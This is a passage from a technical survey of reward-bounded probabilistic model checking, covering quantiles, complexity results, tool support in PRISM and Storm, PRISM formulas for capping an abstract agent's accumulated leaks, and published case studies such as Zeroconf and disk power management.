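|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff procedure, 7 hosts | 229 | 44.7 million | 206,000 | 6 s | 11 s | 2 s |
| Retransmission protocol, 64 frames | 630 | 206.9 million | 0.4 million | 17 s | out of time | 205 s |
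| Randomised consensus, 6 processes | 2,175 | out of time | 1.2 million | 1,383 s | out of time | 305 s |
| Collision protocol, largest version | 8,219 | out of time | 2.7 million | 1,270 s | out of time | 211 s |

State elimination was four to six times faster on the last two models, whose limits are high, but it needs far more memory. On the retransmission protocol it used 14.1 gigabytes, compared with 137 megabytes for modified value iteration. It ran out of memory on a bigger version that modified value iteration solved in 50 seconds. Scheduler enumeration looks like the weakest of the three methods, since it timed out on many instances that the other two solved. The number of policies it has to list can grow exponentially with the number of states.

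All three algorithms also compute the probability for every limit below the chosen one. The user therefore gets the whole distribution of the cost up to that limit, using the memory that the average alone used to take. For a consensus protocol in which six processes toss coins until they agree, Hahn and Hartmanns plotted the best and worst probability of finishing against the number of tosses. The tool can also stop automatically when higher limits no longer change the result, which happened after 4,016 tosses for the best case and 5,607 for the worst. However, it only tests whether the last change was below 10⁻⁶, the kind of stopping rule that failed badly for the slow service earlier. I trust the distribution up to a chosen limit more than the conclusion that higher limits would not change the result.

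The algorithms require every reward to be 0 or 1. A reward of 50 becomes a chain of 50 transitions, and fractions must first be scaled to whole numbers, so the choice of unit affects the running time. A modeller can use a coarser unit and round each cost up, and the computed probability of staying within the limit is then never higher than the true one.

### Policies that watch the budget

When the accumulated reward is limited, an optimal policy may have to depend on how much of the limit remains, but random choices are never necessary.

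Suppose the two-action agent has to finish within 20 steps and may leak at most once. If it always acts `careful`, it never leaks but misses the deadline in more than a third of jobs, so it succeeds with probability 0.642. Always acting `fast` raises this to 0.724, and the best policy reaches 0.779. The best policy acts `fast` until its first leak and then `careful`, except in the last five steps, when it acts `fast` because a careful agent would probably miss the deadline.

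That last switch happens because the query treats a job with two leaks and a job that ends one step late as equally bad, so an agent that is likely to miss the deadline has little reason to avoid another leak. A modeller who wants to prevent this can't rely on the probability bound and needs a separate limit on leaks, for example in a multi-objective query.

This example has two budgets, steps and leaks. A method by Hartmanns, Junges, Katoen and Quatmann extends the budget-by-budget approach to several costs, and Hensel and colleagues describe its use in Storm. The user attaches the costs to the model and puts the limits in the query. Storm then makes a series of model-checking calls on the small model instead of encoding the costs in its states. This uses less memory, which often makes the analysis faster. The number of combinations of remaining budgets stays the same, so the number of calls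 can grow quickly with the number of costs.

### Quantiles

Often nobody knows the right limit in advance. An operator may want to know how many leaks to allow for so that the plan holds in 99% of jobs. The answer is a quantile, the smallest limit within which a run reaches its target with at least a given probability.

In *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, Ummels and Baier (2013) fix the probability and compute the reward bound, an idea they took from operating-system researchers at their university. One of their examples is P>0.9 (wait U≤? crit), where the question mark stands for the bound to be computed. The bound is how long a process must be prepared to wait for a lock to acquire it with a probability above 0.9, whatever the scheduler does. Another example is computing the initial energy a service platform needs to complete all its tasks in more than 98% of cases.

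For the agent, the quantiles follow from the distributions above:

| Required probability | Always `fast` | Coin toss | `fast` with probability 1/3 | One strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 leaks | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The last three columns belong to policies with the same average. In an MDP, the query also has to specify whether the budget should suffice for some policy or for all policies. A leak budget of zero suffices for some policy, because the agent can always choose `careful`. A budget for all policies has to be large enough for the policy in the always `fast` column.

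To compute a quantile, the tool raises the budget one unit at a time until the probability is high enough. It must first check that such a budget exists. The agent with a dead end finishes with probability 10/11, or about 0.909, so no leak budget lets it finish in 95% of jobs, and the quantile is infinite.

Klein, Baier and colleagues added two versions of this search to PRISM (*Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, 2016): an explicit version, which lists the states individually, and a symbolic version, which stores them as decision diagrams. Neither was better on every model. On a self-stabilising algorithm with 18 processes and 262,143 states, the explicit version computed the quantile in 54 seconds, while the fastest symbolic computation took 2,135 seconds. The search needed 392 rounds, and each symbolic round took about five seconds. On a leader-election protocol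 with 168 million states, only the symbolic version gave an answer, after about an hour and a half.

The order of the variables in the decision diagram strongly affects the running time. For a job scheduler with 44 million states, a better order cut the time from 43,833 seconds to 3,808. The largest model in the study was a server with 442 million states. The group computed the least energy the server needs so that, in 95% of cases, it goes a given share of the time without dropping a packet. This took 1,476 rounds and 47 to 61 minutes, depending on the variable order.

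A quantile doesn't reflect how large the cost can get beyond the chosen probability. The agent from the earlier example has a one in 100,000 chance per job of leaking a database of a million records and otherwise leaks nothing. Its 99.99% quantile is zero, although it leaks ten records per job on average, so only the expectation reveals the risk. It makes sense to compute both the quantile and the expectation, or to use a tail-risk measure such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst cases.

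### How hard are budget questions?

The methods described so far work through the cost limit one unit at a time, so their running time grows with the limit's value. A limit of one million takes only seven digits to write down, but checking it takes a million rounds. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so these methods take exponential time.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Ummels and Baier cite a proof by Laroussinie and Sproston that checking a reward-bounded formula is NP-hard even in a Markov chain, when the reward limit and the probability are written in binary. Computing a quantile is therefore NP-hard too, because the formula can be checked by comparing the quantile with the reward limit. For MDPs, Klein and colleagues note that their quantile method's exponential running time is optimal in theory, citing Haase and Kiefer's *The Odds of Staying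 on Budget* (2015).

Markov chains are hard because rewards can be large. If every reward is 0 or 1, Ummels and Baier can double the budget instead of raising it by one. To earn exactly 2r on the way to the target, a run must first earn r, reaching some state t, and then earn another r from t. The probability for 2r is therefore a sum of products of probabilities for r. About 20 doublings reach a budget of a million, and a binary search finds the quantile. With larger rewards, the running time is polynomial in the largest reward. This method doesn't work for MDPs, because the best choice in the first half of the budget depends on what the policy can achieve in the second.

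The search also needs to know when to give up. If a finite quantile exists, then in nearly all cases it is at most

k · n · c · mⁿ

where n is the number of states that a run may pass through before the target, c is the largest reward of any of them and m is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities. The factor k grows as the required probability approaches the highest one achievable without a limit. For the agent that always acts `fast` and a required probability of 0.99, n is 2, c is 1, m is 10 and k is 5, which gives 1,000. The true quantile is 6. The bound proves that the search ends, but as an estimate of the budget it is useless, and the factor mⁿ makes it astronomical for any realistic model.

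The general bound does not apply when every policy must reach the target with probability at least p and p equals the worst-case probability without a cost limit. Ummels and Baier have no comparable bound and no algorithm for this case. They give a six-state example in which the quantile becomes arbitrarily large as one transition probability approaches 1.

Caps that must hold with probability 1 are much easier to compute. An algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the smallest sufficient budget in polynomial time, because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. This budget is either infinite or at most n · c. For the agent, the smallest such cap on leaks is at most 2, if one exists. If the agent always chooses `fast`, no cap exists, because any number of leaks has some chance of occurring.

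Some budget questions have no algorithm for probabilistic timed automata, which are MDPs with real-valued clocks. According to Hahn and Hartmanns, limits on elapsed time or on the costs of single actions are decidable, but limits on a cost that accumulates at different rates in different states, such as battery drain, are not.

### Which tools accept these queries

Support is patchier than for expected rewards, and no single tool covers everything.

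| Tool | Models | Limit on a run's reward | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRMC 1.5 | DTMCs, CTMCs | yes, together with a limit on steps or time | by repeated queries |
| mcsta (Modest), 2016 | MDPs, probabilistic timed automata | yes, with results for all smaller limits | can be read off the distribution |
| Storm, 2020 | DTMCs, MDPs | yes, for several costs at once | yes |
| PRISM, 2016 | DTMCs, MDPs | only if the reward counts steps | no |
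| PRISM with the extension by Klein and colleagues | DTMCs, MDPs | yes, for several costs at once | yes |

MRMC's notation is the closest to that of the logics, with the two intervals directly after the U. Its input is a list of states and transitions rather than a program, so another tool usually has to generate the model. It can't analyse discrete-time MDPs such as the two-action agent. It is the only one of these tools with a direct query for CTMCs with a reward limit, since Storm's cost-bounded queries did not cover continuous time in 2020.

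In 2016, PRISM could compute expected rewards and probabilities with a step limit, but not the probability of staying within a cost limit, which is a surprising gap for such a widely used tool. Klein and colleagues were working with PRISM's developers to add their extension to the main version. Their version of the bounded query adds the counter automatically, which saves the modeller some typing, but the model still grows. For a small limit, such as three leaks, the four-line counter module does the same job.

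## Which limits on accumulated harm can be written as formulas, and which cannot?

A counter is enough to cap the total in a single job. An operator may also want to allow at most two leaks in any ten steps, or to require that the agent do no worse than the system it replaces. The table translates nine limits into PRISM's property language. Several of them need extra memory in the model, such as a counter or an automaton that tracks what the limit depends on during the run. If the automaton also assigns the rewards, reinforcement-learning researchers call it a reward machine.

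| Limit | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 leaks per job on average | `R{"leaks"}<=2 [ F "done" ]` | nothing extra |
| At most 3 leaks in 99% of jobs | `P>=0.99 [ G n<=3 ]` | a counter, or a reward-bounded query |
| At most 3 leaks in every job | `P>=1 [ G n<=3 ]` | a counter |
| At most 0.1 leaks per step in the long run | `R{"leaks"}<=0.1 [ S ]` | nothing extra |
| Never more than 5 records online in the first 100 steps | `P>=0.99 [ G<=100 online<=5 ]` | a variable for the current level |
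| At most 2 leaks in any 10 steps | `P>=0.99 [ G !bad ]` | a sliding-window automaton |
| Leaks never outnumber completed tasks | `P>=0.99 [ G balance>=0 ]` | a counter with no upper limit, so outside PRISM in general |
| At most 2 leaks on average, including those after the job | `R{"leaks"}<=2 [ C ]` | states and rewards for what happens later |
| No more leaks than a reference policy | `R{"leaks"}<=0.5 [ F "done" ]` | the reference's average, here 0.5; outside the model for single jobs |

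Here `n` is the number of leaks so far, `online` is the number of leaked records that anyone can currently read, and `balance` is the number of completed tasks minus the number of leaks. The variable `bad` becomes true when a third leak occurs within ten steps.

### Averages, totals and levels

The original agent meets the first limit because it leaks once per job on average. It fails the second because only 15 jobs in 16 have three leaks or fewer, and it fails the third because any number of leaks is possible. For a cap on every run, `P>=1` is as strict as CTL's "every run", because a run that breaks the cap does so after finitely many steps, and any possible finite sequence of steps has positive probability.

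The long-run rate is an average over deployments. If half of them end up never leaking and the other half leak every tenth step, it is 0.05, so a limit of 0.06 holds. A nested formula gives the share of deployments that meet the limit themselves:

`P=? [ F G (R{"leaks"}<=0.06 [ S ]) ]`

It returns 0.5, the probability that the system ends up for good in states from which the long-run rate is at most 0.06.

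Checking a cap at every moment is useful only for a quantity that can go down, such as the number of records online. A running total of non-negative costs never falls, so if it is within the cap at the deadline, it was within the cap all along. The instantaneous operator `I=t` doesn't replace the formula in the table, because even 101 separate queries for times 0 to 100 would not show how often a single job goes over the limit.

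It is tempting to put an R operator inside P to cap the running total, without a counter:

`P>=1 [ G (R{"leaks"}<=3 [ C ]) ]`

PRISM accepts this formula, but it has a different meaning. The inner part gives the expected number of leaks from each state onwards. For the agent this is never more than 2, so the formula is true even on a run that has already had fifty leaks. An R operator does not count what a run accumulated before the current state, so the modeller has to record that in the state.

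### At most two leaks in any ten steps

Whenever the agent leaks, the model's state must show whether two other leaks happened in the previous nine steps. A total count isn't enough to determine this, because it also includes older leaks.

One solution is to record, for each of the last ten steps, whether the agent leaked. Feeken and Fränzle (2025), in *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints*, count the records this takes. For at most k events in w steps, each state of the model splits into

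(w choose 0) + (w choose 1) + … + (w choose k)

states, where (w choose n) is the number of ways to pick n steps out of w. For two leaks in ten steps this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

A smaller memory is enough. The oldest of the ten steps leaves the window when the next step begins, so only the last nine matter, which gives 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 records. If the only leak was nine steps ago, it can share a window with at most one further leak, so it does not need to be stored. That leaves 45 records, plus one state for "the limit is broken".

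In PRISM, two countdowns can hold this memory. The module below goes with the agent that can act `fast` or `careful`:

```
module window
  x : [0..9] init 0;  // steps for which the latest leak still counts
  y : [0..9] init 0;  // the same for the leak before it
  bad : bool init false;
  [fast]    true -> (x'=max(x-1,0)) & (y'=max(y-1,0));
  [careful] true -> (x'=max(x-1,0)) & (y'=max(y-1,0));
  [back]    true -> (bad'=bad | (y>0)) & (x'=9) & (y'=max(x-1,0));
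endmodule
```

Either both countdowns are 0 or `x` is larger than `y`, so 46 combinations are possible. This version skips the last saving. If `y` is still above 0 when the agent leaks, that leak is the third in ten steps.

The query `Pmin=? [ G !bad ]` returns about 0.931. The worst-case policy always chooses `fast`, and about 6.9% of its jobs break the limit. One in eight of its jobs has at least three leaks, but in nearly half of those the leaks are too far apart to break the limit.

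If `done` restarts the job, the same query returns 0, because an agent that runs forever and can break the limit in any job will eventually do so. The modeller then has to either add a time limit to the formula or give each violation a reward of 1 and cap the long-run rate of violations.

In general the smallest memory has (w choose k) records. WeaklyHard, a software package that builds these automata, gives an example with three states for "at least one success in any three attempts", which is the same as at most two failures, and (3 choose 2) is 3. The number grows quickly:

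| Limit | Records |
|---|---|
| 2 leaks in any 10 steps | 45 |
| 2 leaks in any 300 steps | 44,850 |
| 5 leaks in any 300 steps | about 19.6 billion |

Engineers have the same problem with controllers that can tolerate a few missed deadlines. In *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)*, De Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026) report that the smallest automaton that allows two misses in any 300 jobs has about 45,000 states, and they call its size a notorious obstacle. Combining this automaton with the three-state agent still gives a small model, but combining it with a million-state model gives one too large for most methods. If there are several windows, the state counts of their automata multiply.

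De Maeyer and her co-authors replace the automaton with a smaller one that accepts every permitted sequence and some forbidden ones. This is safe for their purpose because the window limit is an assumption about the deadlines, and a controller that is safe under the larger set of sequences is also safe under the permitted ones. When the agent itself must meet the limit, the same replacement would accept some violations, so the modeller needs a stricter condition, such as at most one leak in each fixed block of 300 steps. Any 300 consecutive steps overlap at most two blocks, so they contain at most two leaks. This condition takes only 600 records, but it also rejects jobs with two leaks in one block, which the original limit allows.

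If the cap has to hold on every run and under every policy, the model needs no window memory. The tool can compute the most leaks possible in any ten steps starting from a reachable state, which takes ten passes over the model. For the agent, this maximum is five leaks.

*Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) brought window objectives to MDPs. These objectives require good behaviour within a set time throughout an infinite run. According to *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025), a policy that maximises the expected value while also guaranteeing a threshold can be found in polynomial time if the window length is fixed. But a window condition on averages is weaker than a limit on the number of leaks in each window. With a limit of 0.2 leaks per step and a window of ten, it requires that after each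 leak, the average since that leak falls to 0.2 at some point within ten steps. Leaks at steps 1, 6 and 8, followed by none until step 16, satisfy this, although the first ten steps contain three leaks. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a version that ignores any finite beginning of the run, so it would allow any amount of early harm.

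### Harm that must not exceed benefit

In a Markov chain, a modeller can easily check a cap on average harm minus average benefit by subtracting one query from another, provided both results are finite. In an MDP that subtraction is not sound, and PRISM does not accumulate positive and negative rewards in one sum. Mark (2017), in *Negative reward*, asked PRISM's user group about a model with both heating and cooling. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, said he knew of no good general algorithm for MDPs, and in 2022 he still described MDPs as harder. The problem is solvable in principle, however. Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, list the problems that have polynomial-time solutions, and these include finding the best expected total accumulated before a target that the system reaches with probability 1.

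PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* allows division of one result by another, so a modeller can divide expected leaks by expected completed tasks. This quotient can differ from the average of the ratios in individual jobs. Suppose half of all jobs have one leak and one completed task, and the other half have no leaks and nine completed tasks. The quotient is 0.5/5 = 0.1 leaks per task, but the average ratio is 0.5.

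A requirement that leaks never outnumber completed tasks applies to the running totals of a single run. Suppose an agent works forever, and in each round it completes a task with probability p and otherwise leaks. If p is 0.6, the probability that leaks ever outnumber completed tasks is (1 − p)/p, or 2/3. If p is 0.5 or less, the probability is 1. Baier, Dubslaff and Klüppelholz use a similar random walk in *Trade-off Analysis Meets Probabilistic Model Checking* to show that even whether a violation is certain can depend on the exact probabilities.

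The balance has no upper limit, so an ordinary bounded counter can give a wrong answer. If the modeller caps it at 20 with `min(balance+1,20)`, any larger surplus is lost, and a long enough sequence of leaks eventually occurs. PRISM then returns 1 instead of 2/3. If the model instead stops at 20 and counts the run as safe, PRISM returns about 0.6666, which is very close to the correct value. Both counters have the same range, and the output doesn't show which answer is wrong.

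For Markov chains, Baier and her co-authors reduce the problem to known algorithms for systems with an unbounded stack, but they note that linear temporal logic becomes undecidable if its formulas can freely compare such running totals. For MDPs with both positive and negative weights, Piribauer and Baier show that an algorithm for the best probability of meeting a bound on the total, or for its quantiles, would solve the Positivity problem. That problem, open for decades, is to decide whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever becomes negative. Some related expectations can be approximated, although Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, found that the optimal policies for these expectations can need infinite memory.

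Checking a guarantee for every run is much easier still. A shortest-path search can check in polynomial time that leaks never outnumber tasks under any policy, by looking for a run in which the number of tasks minus the number of leaks falls below zero. The same method works for a ratio such as "at most one leak per ten tasks", which means that the number of tasks minus ten times the number of leaks never falls below zero.

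### More harm than a reference policy

This comparison needs no new operator if it is between expected values, because a fixed reference policy has a fixed expected number of leaks, which the modeller can compute first and use as the cap. If the reference policy chooses `fast` with probability 1/3, the cap is 0.5.

It is much less clear what it means for the agent to leak more in one particular job than the reference would have. A modeller can run two copies of the model side by side, each with its own counter, and compute how often the agent's count ends up higher. Suppose both copies always act `fast`. If their random outcomes are independent, the agent leaks more than the reference in a third of all jobs, although the two policies are identical. If both copies share the same random outcomes, the agent never leaks more. The original MDP gives the probability of each outcome, but not what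 would have happened in the same job after a different choice. The modeller has to make an assumption about that, which can determine the result.

PCTL formulas describe one run at a time. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic that compares independent runs of a Markov chain, for example to check that a secret input does not affect the distribution of a public output. In *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020), Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues extended the logic to MDPs. They found that checking its formulas is undecidable in general but decidable if policies can use neither memory nor random choices.

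*Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Rewards* (Dobe, Wilke and colleagues, 2022) adds expected rewards, so a formula can require that one policy's expected cost be no higher than another's. Its algorithm has the same restriction on policies. For the agent, it would cover always `fast` and always `careful`, but not the policy that switches to `careful` after the first leak. The logic also compares expectations and probabilities, so it does not specify how to pair the random outcomes of two runs.

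Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, found a class of comparisons between event probabilities that is easier to check and covers policies with memory and random choices. In one example, they simulate a fair coin with a biased one by tossing it twice, using the first result if the two differ and starting again if they agree. The bias can change from toss to toss but stays between 0.59 and 0.61. They give one outcome a reward of 1 and the other −1, then compute the smallest and largest expected reward, which equals the difference between the two outcomes' probabilities. Their prototype, built on Storm, showed that the two probabilities can differ, but by at most 0.1. The negative reward causes no trouble here because each run collects a finite amount.

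### The worst few per cent of jobs

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average harm over a chosen share of the worst jobs. For the agent that very rarely leaks a whole database, the CVaR for the worst 1% of jobs is 1,000 records, compared with an average of 10 across all jobs.

PRISM's R operator has no form for CVaR, but a counter and a second reward structure are enough to compute it. For the original agent, `n` counts the leaks so far, and each leak after the third has a reward of 1. The expected number of leaks beyond the third is 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8. The worst sixteenth of jobs are exactly those with four or more leaks, so they average 3 + (1/8)/(1/16) = 5 leaks.

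A designer can look for the policy with the lowest CVaR in an MDP by finding the minimum expected excess over each threshold q, dividing it by the chosen share, adding q, and taking the smallest result. Piribauer and Baier report that optimising CVaR takes exponential time when rewards are non-negative. With both positive and negative rewards, it is as hard as the Positivity problem.

### Harm outside the horizon

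Every reward operator has a horizon, and a policy can look good by moving harm beyond it. Suppose that the agent can wipe its temporary file before it finishes, which takes five extra steps, or leave the file on an open server. Each later step has a 0.001 chance that someone finds the file. The discovery exposes 50 records, once. Measured from the moment the job ends, the expected harm from the file is:

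| Measure | Exposed records |
|---|---|
| `F "done"` | 0 |
| `C<=100` | 4.8 |
| `C<=1000` | 31.6 |
| `C` | 50 |
| `S` | 0 per step |

F stops counting harm when the target is reached, and C≤t stops at time t, so both miss any harm that comes later. The long-run average is zero for any finite amount of harm. If a designer caps leaks with F and then minimises the number of steps, the resulting policy will never wipe the file, because wiping takes an extra step and leaks after the target is reached don't count towards the cap.

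This is arguably a fault in the model, which the modeller can fix by adding the later states and costs. In this example, adding one state for the abandoned file and one for its discovery makes the total reward C equal the full 50 records. A simpler fix is to put a reward of 50 on the action of leaving the file. F then includes the harm because the cost falls before the target. This works for expected values, but it gives the wrong timing and can give the wrong distribution. If the chance of discovery were only one in ten, the reward would be 5, and no single job in the model would have 50 exposed records.

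The repair is harder when an abandoned file goes on causing harm forever. C is then infinite for every policy with any chance of leaving such a file, even one in a billion. To compare these policies, the modeller has to choose a cut-off or a discount factor, and both reintroduce a horizon.

Extending the horizon can reveal harm that a shorter one misses. For the file, the result rises from 4.8 records at 100 steps to 31.6 at 1,000. But an unchanged result is only weak evidence that no harm comes later. If the harm always arrived after exactly 10,000 steps, the result would be 0 at both horizons.

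The defence also assumes that the modeller knows which facts to record. Suppose that a second leaked record about the same person does more damage than the first. The state `leak` does not include whose record it was, so every leak has the same cost. Tracking which of 100 people the agent has already exposed would take 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but a count from 0 to 100 is enough if everyone is equally likely to be next. A modeller who knows about the effect can often simplify the model in this way. If nobody has thought of the effect, the model has no variable for it, and every query returns the same value whether or not the effect exists.

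## What have these tools been used to verify?

Most published case studies concern costs that engineers can measure with little disagreement, such as the time a protocol takes, the energy a disk uses or the number of repairs a cluster needs. An early overview, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Advances and Challenges of Probabilistic Model Checking*, reports that PRISM's website had more than 50 case studies, on subjects ranging from wireless protocols and contract signing to signalling pathways in cells.

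### What the benchmark suite measures

The PRISM benchmark suite collects models and properties for testing model checkers. It had 30 models when Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker introduced it in *The PRISM Benchmark Suite*, and PRISM now lists 38. A count of the published properties shows which reward operators they use:

| Model type | Models | Properties | With rewards | `F` | `C<=t` | `I=t` | `S` |
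|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTMCs | 7 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CTMCs | 8 | 41 | 19 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| MDPs | 10 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilistic timed automata | 7 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic games | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 38 | 108 | 40 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Outside CTMCs, the properties use only the F reward operator. The CTMC models mostly describe machines and queues that keep running, so their properties need a time limit or a long-run rate. The other models mostly describe protocols and tasks that finish.

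Of the 40 reward properties, 19 measure time and five count steps or rounds. The rest measure quantities such as throughput, repairs, collisions and messages. None uses the total reward, a discount, several objectives or a reward limit on single runs. They all end in `=?` instead of a bound, so the suite tests whether a tool can calculate an expected cost, and the user has to decide whether that cost is acceptable.

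In one contract-signing protocol, two parties release secrets to each other piece by piece, so that neither can stop early with a large advantage. PRISM measures the remaining unfairness with `R{"messages_A_needs"}=? [ F phase=4 ]`, the expected number of messages that party A still needs once party B has what it wants. The Bluetooth property, `R=? [ F rec=mrec {"init"}{max} ]`, gives the expected time until one device has received a set number of replies from another. The filter at the end takes the longest such time over the many possible starting states.

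Even a short formula can be wrong. One of the 15 reward formulas in PRISM's list for MDPs is described as the "maximum expected steps" of a consensus protocol, but it contains `min=?`. A model checker would therefore return the correct minimum instead of the maximum.

### Choosing an address on a network

Andova, Hermanns and Katoen first demonstrated PRCTL on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a small network choose its own IP address. The device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends four messages, called probes, to check whether the address is in use. If another device replies, the joining device starts again with a new address.

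The model in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' overview has seven states. The chosen address is already in use with probability q, and a probe to its owner gets no reply with probability p. The chain moves from the start to `ok` with probability 1 − q and to the first probe with probability q. Each probe leads to the next one with probability p and back to the start otherwise. After four unanswered probes, the chain reaches `err`, and the device starts using an address that belongs to another device.

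One reward structure counts the addresses the device tries, and a second counts the unanswered probes. The formula is the same for both:

`R=? [ F ("ok" | "err") ]`

The target includes both outcomes, so the result is finite. The expected number of addresses x satisfies x = 1 + q·(1 − p⁴)·x, which gives

x = 1/(1 − q·(1 − p⁴))

With 1,000 devices already on the network and p = 0.1, a new device tries 1.016 addresses on average and has 0.0017 unanswered probes. It ends up with a wrong address about 1.6 times in a million.

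This chain leaves out the probes for an address that is free, although they account for most of the waiting. A larger MDP by Forejt and colleagues includes timing. They verified that the protocol finishes with probability 1 and computed the smallest and largest expected time until it does:

| Probes | States | Minimum expected time | Maximum expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57,960 | 13.49 | 14.28 |
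| 6 | 125,697 | 17.49 | 18.28 |
| 8 | 163,229 | 21.49 | 22.28 |

Each extra probe adds two time units. The choices in the MDP change the expected time by only 0.79 units, whatever the number of probes.

Together, the two models let a designer weigh the risk of a wrong address against the time spent waiting. With the figures above, each additional probe makes a wrong address ten times less likely. The fourth probe is worth its two time units if a wrong address does at least as much damage as about 142,000 units of waiting. A fifth is worthwhile only above about 1.4 million. The standard's four probes are therefore the best choice when the damage falls between these values. The designer has to estimate the damage because the models can't supply it.

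### Checking a system in parts

Some models are too large to analyse whole. Forejt and colleagues verify such systems in parts by using a bound on one component as an assumption about another. Their example is the two-job machine from earlier, with 1 unit of time for a fast attempt, 3 for a slow one and a failure probability of 0.1 for fast attempts. If a controller requests s slow attempts on average, the machine needs (2 − s)/0.9 fast attempts to finish the rest, so the expected time is

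T = 3·s + (2 − s)/0.9

Checking the controller alone shows that s is at most 1/2. Given that bound, checking the machine alone shows that T is at most 19/6. Together, the two checks establish the bound on T for the combined system without a model of that system.

The group applied this method to Aspnes and Herlihy's randomised consensus algorithm, in which several processes must agree on a value. The processes toss coins to move a shared counter up or down until it reaches a limit set by a parameter K. The property is the largest expected number of steps in the first few rounds:

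| Processes | K | Rounds | States of the whole model | Exact result | Bound from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 212,758 | 5,057 (553 s) | 5,121 (22 s) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 507,919 | 4,352 (1,362 s) | 4,352 (285 s) |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 29.8 million | out of memory | 4,533 (642 s) |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 65.6 million | out of memory | 11,840 (1,697 s) |

The last two rows are the strongest argument for the method because they give a guaranteed upper limit on a cost that the group could not compute directly. Designers can also use the results to see how many steps a higher counter limit, K, adds. With two processes and three rounds, raising K from 2 to 20 increases the worst-case average from 89 steps to 5,057.

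Forejt and colleagues call the results from the parts "very close" to the exact ones. This is true for most of the consensus models but less so for zeroconf, where the upper bounds on the expected time are 21% to 26% too high. With four probes, for example, the true maximum is 14.28 but the bound is 17.33, so this analysis could not prove that the expected time is at most 15, even though it is.

The paper's table also seems to contain an error. It gives 16.90 as the lower bound on the minimum time with four probes, which is above the exact minimum of 13.49, and 12.90 as the lower bound with six. The two rows are almost certainly swapped, because switching them back puts all three lower bounds exactly 0.59 below the exact values.

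### Power against delay in disk drives

Norman, Parker and colleagues used PRISM to study dynamic power management, which saves energy by switching a device on and off or between several power states. A sleeping disk uses less power, but requests have to wait while it wakes up. The PRISM models of this problem consist of a source of requests, a queue, the disk and a power manager that controls when the disk changes state.

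One of the disks is a Fujitsu drive. In the three-state model in PRISM's *Dynamic Power Management*, the disk is busy, idle or asleep. A request arrives every 0.72 time units on average, and the queue holds up to 20 requests. The power manager controls only the moves between idle and sleep. A four-state model has a standby state, and PRISM gives the code for an optimal policy. This policy wakes the disk from standby when at least eight requests are waiting. Whenever the queue becomes empty, it sends the disk to standby with probability 0.043 and otherwise leaves it idle.

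That odd probability and the agent's 1/3 chance of choosing `fast` both arise because a random choice lets the policy go right up to its performance limit.

In a CTMC, the time between requests is exponentially distributed, but real requests may come in bursts or at regular intervals. In *Dynamic Power Management*, the PRISM team therefore also evaluated the optimal policies with deterministic, Erlang, uniform and Pareto distributions that have the same mean. For each, they computed the expected power consumption and the numbers of waiting and lost requests. This check is useful because a policy that is optimal for one arrival pattern may violate its performance limit under another.

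The IBM disk that Forejt and colleagues used has five power states, according to PRISM (2014). In PRISM's current syntax, their query has the form

`multi(R{"power"}min=? [ C ], R{"queue"}<=a [ C ], R{"lost"}<=b [ C ])`

where a and b are the chosen limits. They could also limit the probability that a request waits more than a given number of steps or that a given number of requests are lost. The first result a designer gets is a surface that shows the least power for each pair of limits. The second is a policy for any point on it, which makes this one of the few case studies whose output is part of a design.

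The smaller example of the machine with two jobs shows how much such a policy depends on the failure rate. A slow attempt uses 10 units of energy and a fast one uses 20. Forejt and colleagues plotted the trade-off for four failure probabilities, and the expected numbers of attempts give these values:

| Probability that a fast attempt fails | Least expected time with at most 30 units of energy | Energy needed to do both jobs fast |
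|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 44.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.83 | 50.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.15 | 57.1 |
| 0.4 | 5.43 | 66.7 |

Suppose the designer assumes a failure probability of 0.1 and installs the best policy for 30 units of energy. If the true probability is 0.4, this policy uses 37.5 units on average.

### The energy budget of a server

Christel Baier's group in Dresden studied a server whose energy use depends on its optional features. One model covers the whole product line, a family of servers that share most of their behaviour but differ in which features they include. The group used the quantile described earlier to find the least energy the server needs so that, in 95% of cases, it goes a given share of the time without dropping a packet.

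The larger of the two models has 442 million states. An array with one number per state would take 3.5 gigabytes, and the calculation needs several such arrays. Klein and colleagues therefore stored both the model and the values as decision diagrams. A better variable order reduced the diagram of the transition matrix from 140,556 nodes to 37,674. The smaller model has 146 million states, and computing its quantile took 11 to 17 minutes, depending on the variable order. PRISM's other symbolic engines had not finished either model after a day.

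Decision diagrams usually work poorly for reward queries, but the server is an exception, probably because its variants share so much behaviour. An earlier study by the same group left the energy question open because the group had no symbolic method for quantiles. The new results show that the computation is possible, but the published comparison covers model sizes and running times, not how much energy a particular feature uses.

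### Sensors, clusters and mainframes

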